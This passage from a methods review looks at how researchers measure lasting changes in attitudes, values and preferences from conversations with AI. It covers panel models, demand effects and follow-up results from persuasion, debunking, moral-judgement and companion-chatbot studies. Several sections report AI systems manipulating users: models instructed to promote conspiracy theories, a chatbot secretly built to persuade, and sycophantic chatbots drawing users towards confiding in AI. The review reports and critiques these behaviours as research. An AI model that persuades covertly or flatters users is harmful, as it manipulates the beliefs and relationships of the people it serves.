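Hamaker and colleagues proposed a random-intercept version, which first splits each measurement into three parts:

attitudeₜ = group averageₜ + personal level + deviationₜ

The model does the same for AI use, then applies the cross-lagged equations only to the deviations. In the example, the deviations are unrelated, so the expected estimate of γ₁ is zero. Researchers can use the model to test whether people who use AI more than usual for them later hold a more favourable attitude than usual for them. It requires at least three waves, so researchers couldn't apply it to the two waves of *Living with AI Companions*.

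The distinction between within-person and between-person relations matters because the two can have opposite signs. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) gives the example that hard exercise can trigger a heart attack in some people, yet people who exercise regularly tend to have fewer heart attacks.

Usami also cautions that a relation within individuals isn't necessarily causal. For example, the random-intercept model doesn't account for a new job that changes both AI use and attitudes between waves. Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2022), in *A comparison of different approaches for estimating cross-lagged effects*, note that such models adjust for unmeasured influences only if those influences stay constant and assumptions about the form of the relationships hold.

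Psychologists still disagree about which model to use. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* rejects the older one, while *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* argues against using the newer one routinely. Defenders of the older model argue that many psychological theories are about longer-lasting differences, as Hamaker (2023) notes in a review of the dispute, *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*.

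That argument is somewhat persuasive for preference drift. If an assistant had already shifted heavy users' attitudes before the first wave, the shift would be part of their personal levels, and the random-intercept model would remove it along with the effects of age and upbringing. Researchers using the older model can mistake existing differences for effects of AI, while those using the newer one can make the opposite mistake. Changing the model can't solve this, because the panel has no data on these people from before they used AI.

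Assuming the wrong time lag can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. *Reciprocal relationships, reverse causality, and temporal ordering* presents a case in which the cause acts immediately, but the analyst uses its value from the previous wave. Suppose AI use fluctuates independently from wave to wave, and each extra unit immediately raises support by β. The change in support between waves 2 and 3 is then β × (use₃ − use₂), plus error. The analyst relates this change to use₂ − use₁. Because use₂ has opposite signs in the two expressions, the expected estimate is −0.5β, so a true effect of 0.10 would appear as −0.05.

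### When participants guess what the study is about

A demand effect is a change in answers that occurs because participants guess what the researchers expect. Random assignment doesn't prevent it, because receiving an assistant gives people a clue about what that is. If a quarter of those who receive one guess that it should make them favour the tax, and raise their answers by 0.20 SD to be helpful, the group's average rises by 0.05 SD. In the encouragement design, if the average rose by the same amount among everyone encouraged, the formula would give a false effect of 0.125 SD.

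Experiments that compare versions of an assistant are less vulnerable to demand effects, because both groups use AI and may not know how their versions differ. Zhao and colleagues made their groups more alike by having the control group give up AI for a day, partly to reduce these effects. Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group's reported time on AI was 0.43 SD lower than the control group's, but account data showed no significant difference. Some participants may have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. However, only 326 people shared their account data, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a real reduction.

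Broockman and colleagues tested a stronger defence, which is to make the survey and the treatment look unrelated. They recruited 1,982 voters in Los Angeles to an online survey from the University of California, Berkeley. Most of its questions were not about abortion. Volunteers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center then visited the voters at home. They talked to a random half about abortion, hoping to increase support for legal access, and to the rest about recycling. One week and five weeks after the visits, the university surveyed the people the volunteers had reached.

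The conversations about abortion had no detectable effect, and the confidence intervals ruled out increases in support of more than about 0.05 SD. If participants had been adjusting their answers to please the researchers, support should have risen. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that separating the survey from the visits worked, because Broockman and colleagues didn't test a version in which the same organisation ran both.

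A study of AI could copy this arrangement. A university would recruit people to a general opinion survey, and some weeks later a separate team would offer a random half of them an AI assistant. The team could offer the control group something unrelated, such as a language-learning app. The sugar-tax questions would appear among dozens of others, with nothing about AI until the end.

The main difficulty is consent. Researchers need permission to link people's conversations to their survey answers, but asking for it could reveal that the two are connected. In the proposed six-month experiment, researchers would tell participants that the study is about AI use and political attitudes. This is open, but participants might guess the hypothesis. A compromise is to ask at the start for general permission to link records from several studies, and to explain the full purpose afterwards. An ethics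 committee would have to agree that this is adequate consent.

### When the assistant changes during the study

An AI assistant may change while people are using it, unlike a drug in a clinical trial. Suppose an assistant raises support for the tax by 0.01 SD a month from January to March, and an updated model raises it by 0.03 SD a month from April to June. The six-month total of 0.12 SD is a correct estimate for people who used the service in those months, but the average of 0.02 SD a month is too high for the first model and too low for the second.

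A control group doesn't solve this problem, because only users get the update. One solution is to build an assistant for the study and keep it fixed. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) used a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with brief, constant instructions, including a 150-word limit on replies. But a fixed assistant becomes outdated, and participants may prefer the one they already have.

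Researchers who study a commercial assistant can instead vary when people start using it. They could randomly assign a third of participants to start in January, a third to start in April and a third to never start, then compare each of the first two groups with the last after three months of use. If the company updates the model on 1 April, the first comparison measures the old model's effect and the second measures the new one's. Other events in those months could still make people more or less open to influence, so a difference between the two results wouldn't necessarily come from the update.

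Memory and personalisation cause a different problem, because they make the assistant behave differently for different users. In Akbulut and colleagues' memory group, the model's record of each person grew every day, so by the fifth day no two people had quite the same assistant. Someone who often complains about taxes may get different replies about the sugar tax from someone who doesn't. Researchers can still measure the average effect of memory by switching it on for a random half of users. But if they compare users according to what the assistant remembers about them, they are comparing people who were different to begin with.

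For these reasons, a study should record which model each person used, whether memory was on, and, with permission, the conversations themselves. The six-month proposal would store only topic categories by default, which protects privacy. From those categories, researchers could tell whether people discussed the sugar tax, but not whether the assistant favoured it.

Knowing what users discussed helps researchers interpret a small average effect. If only 5 per cent of users discuss food policy, and their support rises by 0.40 SD, the average across all users rises by 0.02 SD. A study that reported only the average would miss a large effect on a few people.

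But comparing users who discussed the tax with users who didn't would be an unreliable way to estimate that larger effect, because people choose their topics, and those who ask about a sugar tax may already be changing their minds about it. Akbulut and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the topic of every conversation. In a longer study, researchers could send a random half of users occasional suggestions to ask about food policy, and the other half suggestions about something else, without otherwise intervening in their conversations.

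## What follow-ups after a single conversation show

The simplest test of lasting influence is to randomly assign people to one conversation with a model, then question them right afterwards and again weeks or months later. Several teams have done this. Their experiments give the most direct estimates so far of how much of a change lasts after the conversation ends. But they can't measure the effects of daily use, and in most of them the researchers told the model to persuade.

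### Beliefs about conspiracies

In the best-known study, from 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory chat with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. When the model argued against the theory, belief fell by about a fifth on average compared with people who chatted about something else. The effect showed no sign of fading when the researchers questioned people again after ten days and after two months.

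That is unusually durable, but a conspiracy theory is a belief, and an attitude to a tax might not behave the same way.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether such conversations also change how people judge later events. They ran one experiment with 472 Americans just after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another with 1,042 after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All participants suspected a conspiracy. Some talked to a model that tried to change their minds, while others chatted about an unrelated topic or read a list of known facts. Compared with the unrelated chat, the debunking conversation lowered belief in a conspiracy by about 7 points on a 100-point scale in both experiments (0.38 and 0.37 SD).

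The researchers surveyed people about the second attempt on Trump's life, which came two months after the first. Those who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of saying that the truth would stay hidden from most people.

The Kirk experiment's preregistered follow-up found smaller effects. About a month after the conversations, 872 people (84 per cent) answered questions about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. Belief in a conspiracy was only 0.5 points lower in the debunking group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 points higher. Belief in conspiracy theories in general was 3.3 points lower, but the confidence interval almost reached zero. There was also some evidence that return rates differed between the groups.

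Because these follow-ups asked about new events, they measure whether the effect spread, which is a harder test than whether the original change remained.

Costello and colleagues also used a method from Lin and colleagues (2025), who ran experiments on AI and voting. It predicts each person's follow-up answer from their answers just before and just after the conversation. The weight on the "after" answer is meant to measure how much of the immediate change persisted. Costello and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive, because something other than the conversation could have influenced both later answers.

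Random error is another reason for caution. Suppose a conversation lowers belief by 0.40 SD in half the sample, and the whole effect has gone a month later. If the question has a reliability of 0.66, beliefs are otherwise unchanged and all errors are independent, the weight on the "after" answer is:

(0.66 − 0.66²) / (1.04 − 0.66²) = 0.37

Here 1.04 is the variance of the "after" answers, which the conversation slightly increased. The weight isn't zero because the "after" answer helps correct the error in the "before" answer. A reader could easily mistake this weight for 37 per cent persistence when nothing persisted. Comparing the randomly assigned groups at follow-up avoids the problem.

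Models can also raise belief in conspiracies. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom chose a theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when told to argue against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when told to argue for it. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory whatever its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

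Nobody knows how long those increases would have lasted, because the researchers had a model correct the false claims straight afterwards. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief to 5.8 points below its starting level. Leaving people misinformed for two months would have been hard to justify, so the evidence on persistence comes mostly from changes that researchers considered helpful or harmless. It may not apply to deception.

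### Policy opinions after a month and after several months

Effects on policy opinions have faded much more. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments in which AI models tried to persuade British adults on political issues. The first, in December 2024 and January 2025, had 29,560 participants and a follow-up after one month. Conversations averaged about nine minutes. Participants gave their opinions on a three-question scale from 0 to 100. Some read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it.

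The table compares each group with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. It includes only people who answered both surveys.

| What people did | Effect straight afterwards | Effect after one month (95% interval) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to GPT-4o, first conversation | 8.8 points | 3.2 points (2.1 to 4.2) | 36% |
| Talked to GPT-4o, second conversation | 9.0 points | 3.8 points (2.9 to 4.6) | 42% |
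| Read a message by GPT-4o | 6.1 points | 3.0 points (1.5 to 4.5) | 50% |

In a direct comparison, talking to the model was initially 2.9 points more persuasive than reading the message, but only 0.1 points more persuasive a month later. The later estimate is too imprecise to rule out a remaining advantage of about a point, but most of the added effect of conversation seems to have disappeared by then. Perhaps people remember only an argument or two, which a short text can supply just as well.

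The share remaining also depends on how much of the immediate effect was real. If 2 of the 8.8 points came from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and they had stopped doing this a month later, the real effect fell from 6.8 points to 3.2. That would mean 47 per cent of it remained, instead of 36 per cent.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had a longer follow-up, of five to ten months. British participants discussed policy proposals with a model or a human persuader, while a control group chatted with GPT-4o about something neutral. Participants averaged about four conversations each, so the study does not strictly test the effect of a single conversation. The models' immediate effect was 12.9 points. When the researchers questioned 2,782 people again, the effect was 1.9 points, or 15 per cent of the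 original.

That remainder is small, but larger than a steady decline would leave. If an effect kept 40 per cent of its size every month, as the one-month results might suggest, only 1 per cent would be left after five months (0.40⁵ = 0.01), and the 12.9 points would have shrunk to 0.1. So part of the effect may fade slowly or not at all. But this inference combines two experiments that used different models and conversations. One experiment with both follow-ups would be much better evidence.

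Even a 1.9-point shift could matter. If opinions have a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points, that shift is 0.08 SD, about as much as attitudes in Lersch's panels changed in ten years. But those panels asked about subjects such as family and politics in general, and people's views on these may be harder to change than their views on a particular policy proposal.

### Feelings about political parties

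In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) studied how people feel about each other's parties. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and discussed it with a GPT-4.1 chatbot for up to four exchanges. The chatbot posed as a supporter of the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. In the comparison group, it posed as a supporter of the participant's own party and agreed.

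People who met an agreeable opponent became less polarised. The gap between their warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by 5.3 points, from an average of 47.5. When a supporter of their own party disagreed with them, the gap fell by 3.1 points.

At least four weeks later, 1,627 people (82 per cent) answered a second survey, which the researchers presented as an unrelated study. Only one of the differences between groups was still statistically significant. People who had met a supporter of their own party who disagreed with them still saw that party as further from their own position on the issue, by 3.9 points, down from 5.4 at first. Unlike the feelings of warmth, this is a belief about what other people think, and one surprising encounter may be enough to change it.

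The other effects may not have disappeared completely. The 3.1-point reduction had a margin of error of about 1.6 points even before anyone dropped out, so half of the reduction could have remained a month later without being statistically significant.

People's own positions on the issue didn't change even in the first survey, so there was no shift in policy opinion to follow up. A chatbot that merely disagrees may have much less effect than one instructed to persuade. The study also couldn't have detected an effect shared by all four kinds of conversation, because everyone talked to a chatbot about politics.

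### Two studies of morals and values

Two experiments from 2026 tested for changes in values, which are deeper than policy views, and their results seem to contradict each other. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that five minutes of conversation changed moral judgements for at least two weeks. Rahman and colleagues used a shortened form of Schwartz's values questionnaire and found a change that disappeared within minutes.

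| | Teng and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 53 young adults in Hong Kong, of whom 47 returned | 200 American adults, all of whom finished |
| Model's instructions | Push the person's rating up or down without saying so | Help the person think, and recommend nothing |
| Outcome | How immoral a particular act is, from 1 to 9 | How much 19 short descriptions of people resemble the respondent |
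| Comparison | Other acts, with small talk in place of persuasion | Other people, who read a fixed AI-written text |
| Last measurement | The same acts, 14 to 16 days later | New descriptions after the next task, in a session of about half an hour |

In Hong Kong, participants rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot built on ByteDance's Doubao model. The chatbot tried to make them more lenient about acts they had rated above 5 and stricter about acts they had rated below 5. Instead of discussing the other four acts, they chatted about subjects such as cats and dogs.

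Among the 47 people who returned, the average of the ratings the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. The further fall of 0.17 points was not statistically significant, and ratings of the undiscussed acts fell by the same amount over those two weeks, from 5.55 to 5.38. Compared with those acts, the effect was 0.47 points on both occasions, although Teng and colleagues describe it as strengthening over time.

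Regression to the mean makes even that figure doubtful, because the chatbot tried to lower only ratings that were already high. The undiscussed acts were a mixture of high and low ratings, whose movements towards the middle partly cancel out. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.66 and the average act gets 5.58, an act that someone rates 7.48 should get this the next time, with no persuasion at all:

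0.66 × 7.48 + 0.34 × 5.58 = 6.83

The ratings ended up almost exactly there. Teng and colleagues don't report how reliable their ratings were, so the match may be a coincidence, but it shows how much of the two-week result random error could explain.

Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by separating out the undiscussed acts that had also started above 5. Over the five minutes of conversation, only the ratings of discussed acts fell, which is fairly good evidence of an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, the ratings of undiscussed acts fell significantly and those of discussed acts did not. They conclude from this that the persuasion lasted. But the ratings of discussed acts had already fallen, so when those of undiscussed acts fell too, the difference between them shrank. The paper doesn't report the most important comparison, the change from the first rating to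 the last for high-rated acts of both kinds.

Memory could explain the delay. If people remembered their first rating five minutes later but not after two weeks, they would repeat it at first, errors included, and regression to the mean would appear only at the follow-up.

The evidence for a shift towards stricter judgements is somewhat better. Among 26 people, ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. On the same assumption about reliability, regression to the mean would explain about half of the total rise. Some of the shift may well have lasted, but 26 people are too few to say how much.

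Rahman and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing randomly assigned groups. Participants gave written advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better job in a city where their partner doesn't want to live. They answered a third of the values questionnaire after each dilemma. Before advising on the second, 150 people discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and 50 read a text that combined the three models' points.

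After the conversations, people gave more weight to their own interests relative to those of others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and came mostly from values such as success and power. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08 points.

The gap narrowed partly because the control group's scores rose by 0.11 points between the second and third dilemmas, while the conversation groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on each difference is about 0.26 points. The shift clearly shrank, but for any one model, half of the original shift could still remain.

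### Why the two results differ

The difference in delay can't explain the contrast, at least in any simple way. If effects fade with time, the remaining effect should have been larger in the experiment with a delay of minutes, but it was larger in the one with a delay of two weeks.

The models' instructions are a more plausible reason, since arguments aimed at a particular judgement may have a more lasting effect than a general discussion of a dilemma. But Hackenburg and colleagues also told their models to persuade, and about 60 per cent of the effect in their 2025 experiment had disappeared after a month. No study has randomly assigned people to models with each kind of instruction and followed up both groups with the same questions.

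The samples differ in age, country and language as well as in size. Young adults changed a little more than older ones in the General Social Survey, so a group with an average age of 23 might retain more of any shift. Neither experiment can test this, because each had only one kind of sample.

The researchers' final questions seem more important. In Hong Kong, people rated the same acts they had discussed, so they could draw on any arguments they remembered. In the American experiment, they had moved on to a different dilemma and answered different questions. The Hong Kong experiment tested whether people kept a conclusion. The American one tested whether a conversation about one problem still influenced their priorities after they had worked on another, which is a harder test to pass. If Rahman and colleagues had returned to the second dilemma two weeks later, they might have found that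 people's advice on it was still different.

This, together with regression to the mean, could explain most of the apparent contradiction. The two results give little reason to think that morals are easier to change permanently than values are.

"Moral values" is also the wrong name for what Teng and colleagues measured. A rating of one manager's decision is a judgement of a particular act, so it is closer to an attitude than to a value. The chatbot was instructed to mention things like pressure on the person and the chance to put matters right. Someone who hears these may picture a more excusable manager and lower their rating without caring any less about fairness. The question could even mean something different to them, since they are no longer rating the act they first imagined.

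Ratings of how much punishment each person deserved fit this narrower reading. They moved a little in the chatbot's direction straight after the conversation, but two weeks later the overall difference from the undiscussed acts had disappeared. A change in people's values would probably have affected both kinds of rating. Researchers could test for such a change by asking about acts that the chatbot never mentioned but that raise the same principle, such as a teacher giving a friend's child a better mark. If people became more lenient about those too, and stayed so, there would be a stronger case that their values had changed.

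### What the studies checked

The experiments are strongest on attrition and weakest on whether participants interpreted the questions the same way each time. Several used a single rating for their main outcome, which rules out a test of measurement invariance. To guard against demand effects, they mostly rely on a control group that also used AI. That helps, but people who have just heard many arguments in ten minutes can usually tell which way the conversation was meant to move them.

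The studies other than the 2024 conspiracy experiments each had only one follow-up, so they can't show whether an effect was still fading or had levelled off.

| Study | Reliability | Invariance | Attrition | Demand effects | Follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy, 2025 | Three questions; no figure reported | No test reported | Tested straight after the conversation; later results cover only people who answered twice | No test reported | 1, after a month |
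| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy, 2026 | One rating | Not testable with one rating | Checks reported | Control group chatted about a neutral topic | 1, after 5–10 months |
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracies, 2026 | Several questions | Not applicable, as the follow-ups asked about new events | Tested; some sign of unequal return in the Kirk experiment | Control groups chatted about something else or read facts | 1 per experiment, after 1–2 months |
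| Kim and colleagues, parties | One rating for people's own position | Not testable with one rating | 18% lost; no difference found between groups | Follow-up presented as an unrelated study | 1, after at least 4 weeks |
| Teng and colleagues, moral judgements | Not reported | Not reported | 6 of 53 lost; similar to the rest in age, sex and first ratings | Asked only how likeable and convincing each chatbot was | 1, after 2 weeks |
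| Rahman and colleagues, values | 0.66 to 0.84 for each third of the questionnaire | The three forms gave equivalent scores; no test between groups reported | Nobody lost | Described to participants as a study of advice-giving | 1, in the same session |

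## What studies of weeks or months of use show

Daily use could change people more than a single conversation does, because small effects might add up, or less, because most everyday chats don't concern any particular policy or value. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in a field experiment with 3,160 people.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

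Kalla randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first used a custom chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, this chatbot argued against the person's existing view of it, without revealing that it was designed to persuade. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

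Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which is equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

This is the most direct evidence so far on whether weeks of use can shift a political attitude, but the small estimate is probably less precise than it looks. If the three groups were equal in size, nearly everyone finished, and answers before and after correlated at 0.60, the margin of error would be about 0.07 SD, and the true effect could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.10 SD. That range rules out an effect close to that of the open conversation, but not one larger than the 0.07 SD by which attitudes in Lersch's panels changed over ten years.

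The 0.034 SD effect is also an average over everyone who had the covert chatbot, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. If the policy came up for all of them, covert persuasion is weak. If it came up for only one person in ten, the effect on those people was about 0.34 SD, nearly as large as the open conversation's. The average is the right figure for predicting an election, but it could poorly predict the effect on someone who discusses politics with an assistant every evening.

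What eight weeks imply for a year depends on how quickly each small push fades. Suppose the chatbot adds the same amount, a, every week, and a share k of the accumulated effect survives from one week to the next. Then:

effect after n weeks = a × (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k)

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiment, about 40 per cent of the effect of a conversation remained after a month, which corresponds to a k of about 0.81. At that rate, an effect of 0.034 SD at eight weeks would level off at about 0.042 SD, however long people kept using the chatbot. If nothing faded, the effect would reach 0.22 SD after a year. The true figure is probably closer to 0.042 SD, though small effects remained after five to ten months in the later experiment, which suggests that some of each conversation's effect may last.

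The gap between covert and open persuasion may be smaller than it looks. The open conversation came last, so if people answered soon afterwards, its effect had little time to fade, whereas any effect from the covert chatbot's first week had almost two months to fade. If only 15 per cent of the open conversation's effect remained after several months, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' longer follow-up, 0.36 SD would shrink to about 0.05. People could also tell what the open conversation was for, much more easily than with covert persuasion, so a demand effect may have inflated the 0.36.

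Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for campaigns trying to reach uninterested people. This reasoning applies less to people who ask an assistant which side of an argument is stronger, since they start the conversation themselves.

The result is weak evidence about ordinary assistants, because both groups in the main comparison used a chatbot and any effect the two chatbots shared cancels out. If the unmodified one leaned towards one side of the policy and moved its users that way, the 0.034 SD wouldn't show it. The experiment measures only how much someone could add, by secretly tampering with an assistant, to whatever effect it already has on its users.

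An effect measured at the end of eight weeks of use also doesn't show how much would remain after people stopped. An effect this small would be very hard to track over time. If half of it remained, a study would need about 17,000 people in each group to estimate that half to within 0.017 SD, assuming the same correlation between answers.

Shortly before Kalla's paper appeared, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reported no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world and argued that the persuasive power seen in experiments has not carried over. Kalla's result supports this argument for covert persuasion. But this lack of evidence is only weak evidence against small effects, because nobody could detect a shift of 0.034 SD in public opinion without a randomised control group.

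### What the other experiments asked people to do

Other experiments have had people use AI repeatedly, or give it up, for between five days and five weeks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested Replika, an AI companion app, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. The table also includes the sycophancy trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the personalisation trial by Akbulut and colleagues and the stopping experiment by Zhao and colleagues. The last row is a 2024 experiment by Mohit Chandra and colleagues. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* reports a follow-up of its participants a year later.

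| Study | People | What researchers asked them to do | Comparison | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Talk to ChatGPT for at least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | Text or two kinds of voice, and three kinds of topic; no group without AI | End of week 4 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | Discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | End of week 3 |
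| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | Discuss relationships with a model on five days running | Model with or without personal information | After the fifth session |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | Chat with Replika for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Word games such as Wordle | Four weeks after the task ended |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | Give up AI assistants for 14 days | Give them up for one day | Two weeks after the 14 days |
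| Chandra and colleagues | 149 | Use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least 10 minutes a day for five weeks | Use AI as usual | A year later, with 114 people |

The main outcomes in these six experiments were feelings, habits and opinions of AI rather than political attitudes or broad values, so Kalla's experiment is the only one here that bears directly on policy opinions. The others are useful because some asked what people want, and they show what goes wrong when researchers try to measure change over weeks.

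Most of these studies also assigned personal conversations, which are a small part of ordinary use. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 per cent of messages, while practical guidance, looking for information and writing each accounted for roughly a quarter. Talking about one's private life every day may therefore have a real effect that few users of these products experience.

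### Whom people want to confide in

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes close to testing for preference drift. Over three weeks, they asked people how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller (0.19 SD) on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. By the end, people were nearly as inclined to ask the sycophantic chatbot as to ask close friends and family.

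This difference appeared early and lasted through all three weeks, so it looks more like an immediate effect sustained by continued use than one that built up slowly. People's sense that the chatbot understood them did grow over time, and faster with the sycophantic version, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. By contrast, Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2021 study in which 118 people had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks and liked it less over time. Mitsuku was far less capable than current models, so early results like these are a poor guide to how people respond now.

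Both of Ibrahim and colleagues' figures compare one chatbot with another, so they measure only the added effect of flattery, not the overall effect of using AI. They also come from a period when people were still using the chatbot, so they don't show whether people would go back to preferring their friends' advice a month after they stopped.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a similar shift in a longer, 28-day study. Daily conversations moved people's preferences about whom to talk to away from humans and towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

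This is almost certainly a new analysis of the MIT and OpenAI trial. The two papers share two researchers, and both describe a collaboration with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day over four weeks, on personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. The papers should therefore count as one experiment, because anything unusual about those people or that month could have affected both sets of results.

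Evidence about the effects of personal conversations is stronger when researchers assigned the topic than when participants chose it. Researchers gave one group a personal prompt every day, such as one asking them to reflect on what they were most grateful for. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, a difference between that group and the group with non-personal prompts would be an effect of the prompts. But people with open-ended topics chose whether to talk about their private lives. If those who did so came to prefer AI, they may already have been looking for someone new to confide in.

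Two shorter experiments in the same paper make a causal effect more plausible. People said whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with a human or an AI. Shi and colleagues then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute conversation. Those who talked to an AI became more willing to choose one, even if they had first asked for a human. Shi and colleagues measured this preference right after the conversation, so the experiments don't show how long the shift lasted.

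The two analyses of the four-week trial also give different impressions of how personal conversations affect people's ties to AI. Fang and colleagues found that people with personal prompts reported slightly less emotional dependence on the chatbot, but slightly more loneliness, than people with open-ended topics. The dependence scale mostly measures distress when the chatbot is unavailable, and a person can prefer to confide in an AI without feeling that distress. If the trial had measured only dependence, the results would have suggested that personal conversations weaken people's ties to AI, even though their preferences were moving towards it.

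The estimates for dependence and problematic use also exclude any change during the first week, because researchers took the first measurement after a week of conversations and adjusted the final scores for it. The average dependence score at that point was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, so it had little room to fall.

Akbulut and colleagues found changes in people's stated willingness to seek advice from humans after five days. But everyone in the trial talked to a model, so there was no comparison group without AI use, and five days is very short for a study of drift. They chose a sample size to detect differences of 0.30 SD between versions of the model, so they could easily have missed smaller ones.

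Their sample also had a less obvious form of dropout, because the researchers excluded anyone who missed a session. The remaining 992 people each had five conversations, for a total of 4,960. If people who disliked a version of the model were more likely to skip a day, the remaining groups were no longer fully comparable.

Akbulut and colleagues also describe a 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues, which varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged users to form a relationship with it. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations had no effect on people's social and emotional health. But people came to see it more as a friend than as a tool, and more as something conscious. These beliefs about AI seem to change more easily than other parts of people's lives.

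### Worse company or a higher standard

People who used the sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial also became less satisfied with their social lives. Their average satisfaction with real-world interactions was 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral chatbot (a difference of 0.20 SD). Yet they spent about as much time with other people.

One explanation is that people's conversations with others got worse. Another is that the conversations stayed the same, but people began to judge them by a higher standard after getting used to a listener who always understands. Ibrahim and colleagues favour the second, which would be a case of recalibration.

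This shift in standards may be the most important result, because expecting more from friends could affect those friendships even if the friends haven't changed. If only the standard rose, it might fall again within weeks after people stopped using the chatbot. But if their conversations with friends got worse, they might need to work on improving them.

An anchoring vignette could help separate them. Researchers could describe a friend who listens for ten minutes, offers one piece of advice and changes the subject, and ask all participants how satisfying that conversation would be. Lower ratings from users of the sycophantic chatbot would suggest that their standards had risen.

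Ibrahim and colleagues did test a third possibility, that flattery had turned people against those they were quarrelling with. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot were no more likely to blame the other person, and no less able to see that person's side, than those who talked to a neutral chatbot. This makes it more likely that some of the gap Cheng and colleagues found came from people softening after a chatbot disapproved of them.

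Over the three weeks, flattery had no detectable effect on intellectual humility (0.01 SD) or on how favourably people compared themselves with the average person (0.06 SD). If the groups were of equal size, the margin of error was about 0.15 SD, so a small effect is still possible. But the results suggest that repeated flattery doesn't steadily inflate people's opinions of themselves.

All these comparisons of averages assume measurement invariance, meaning that the questions meant the same thing in every wave and group. Guingrich and Graziano checked their scales with Cronbach's alpha, and *Early Signals* reports that a model with four kinds of motivation for using AI fitted people's answers well. These checks are useful, but neither shows that the assumption holds. Even a full invariance test would probably miss a rise in people's expectations of friendship if it lowered their answers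 to all the satisfaction questions together.

### Loneliness with and without AI

Several of these experiments measured loneliness, which is a good test of whether results from different designs agree, though it is neither an attitude nor a value. At first, the loneliness results seem to disagree across designs.

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people were slightly less lonely after four weeks of talking to ChatGPT, though they also spent slightly less time with others. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference in loneliness between people who chatted with Replika and people who played word games. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations.

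The first result is the weakest evidence. Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, so the fall in loneliness can't be compared with any change in people who didn't use one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could have caused it. About half their participants had used ChatGPT at least a few times a week before the trial, and five extra minutes a day may not have changed their lives much.

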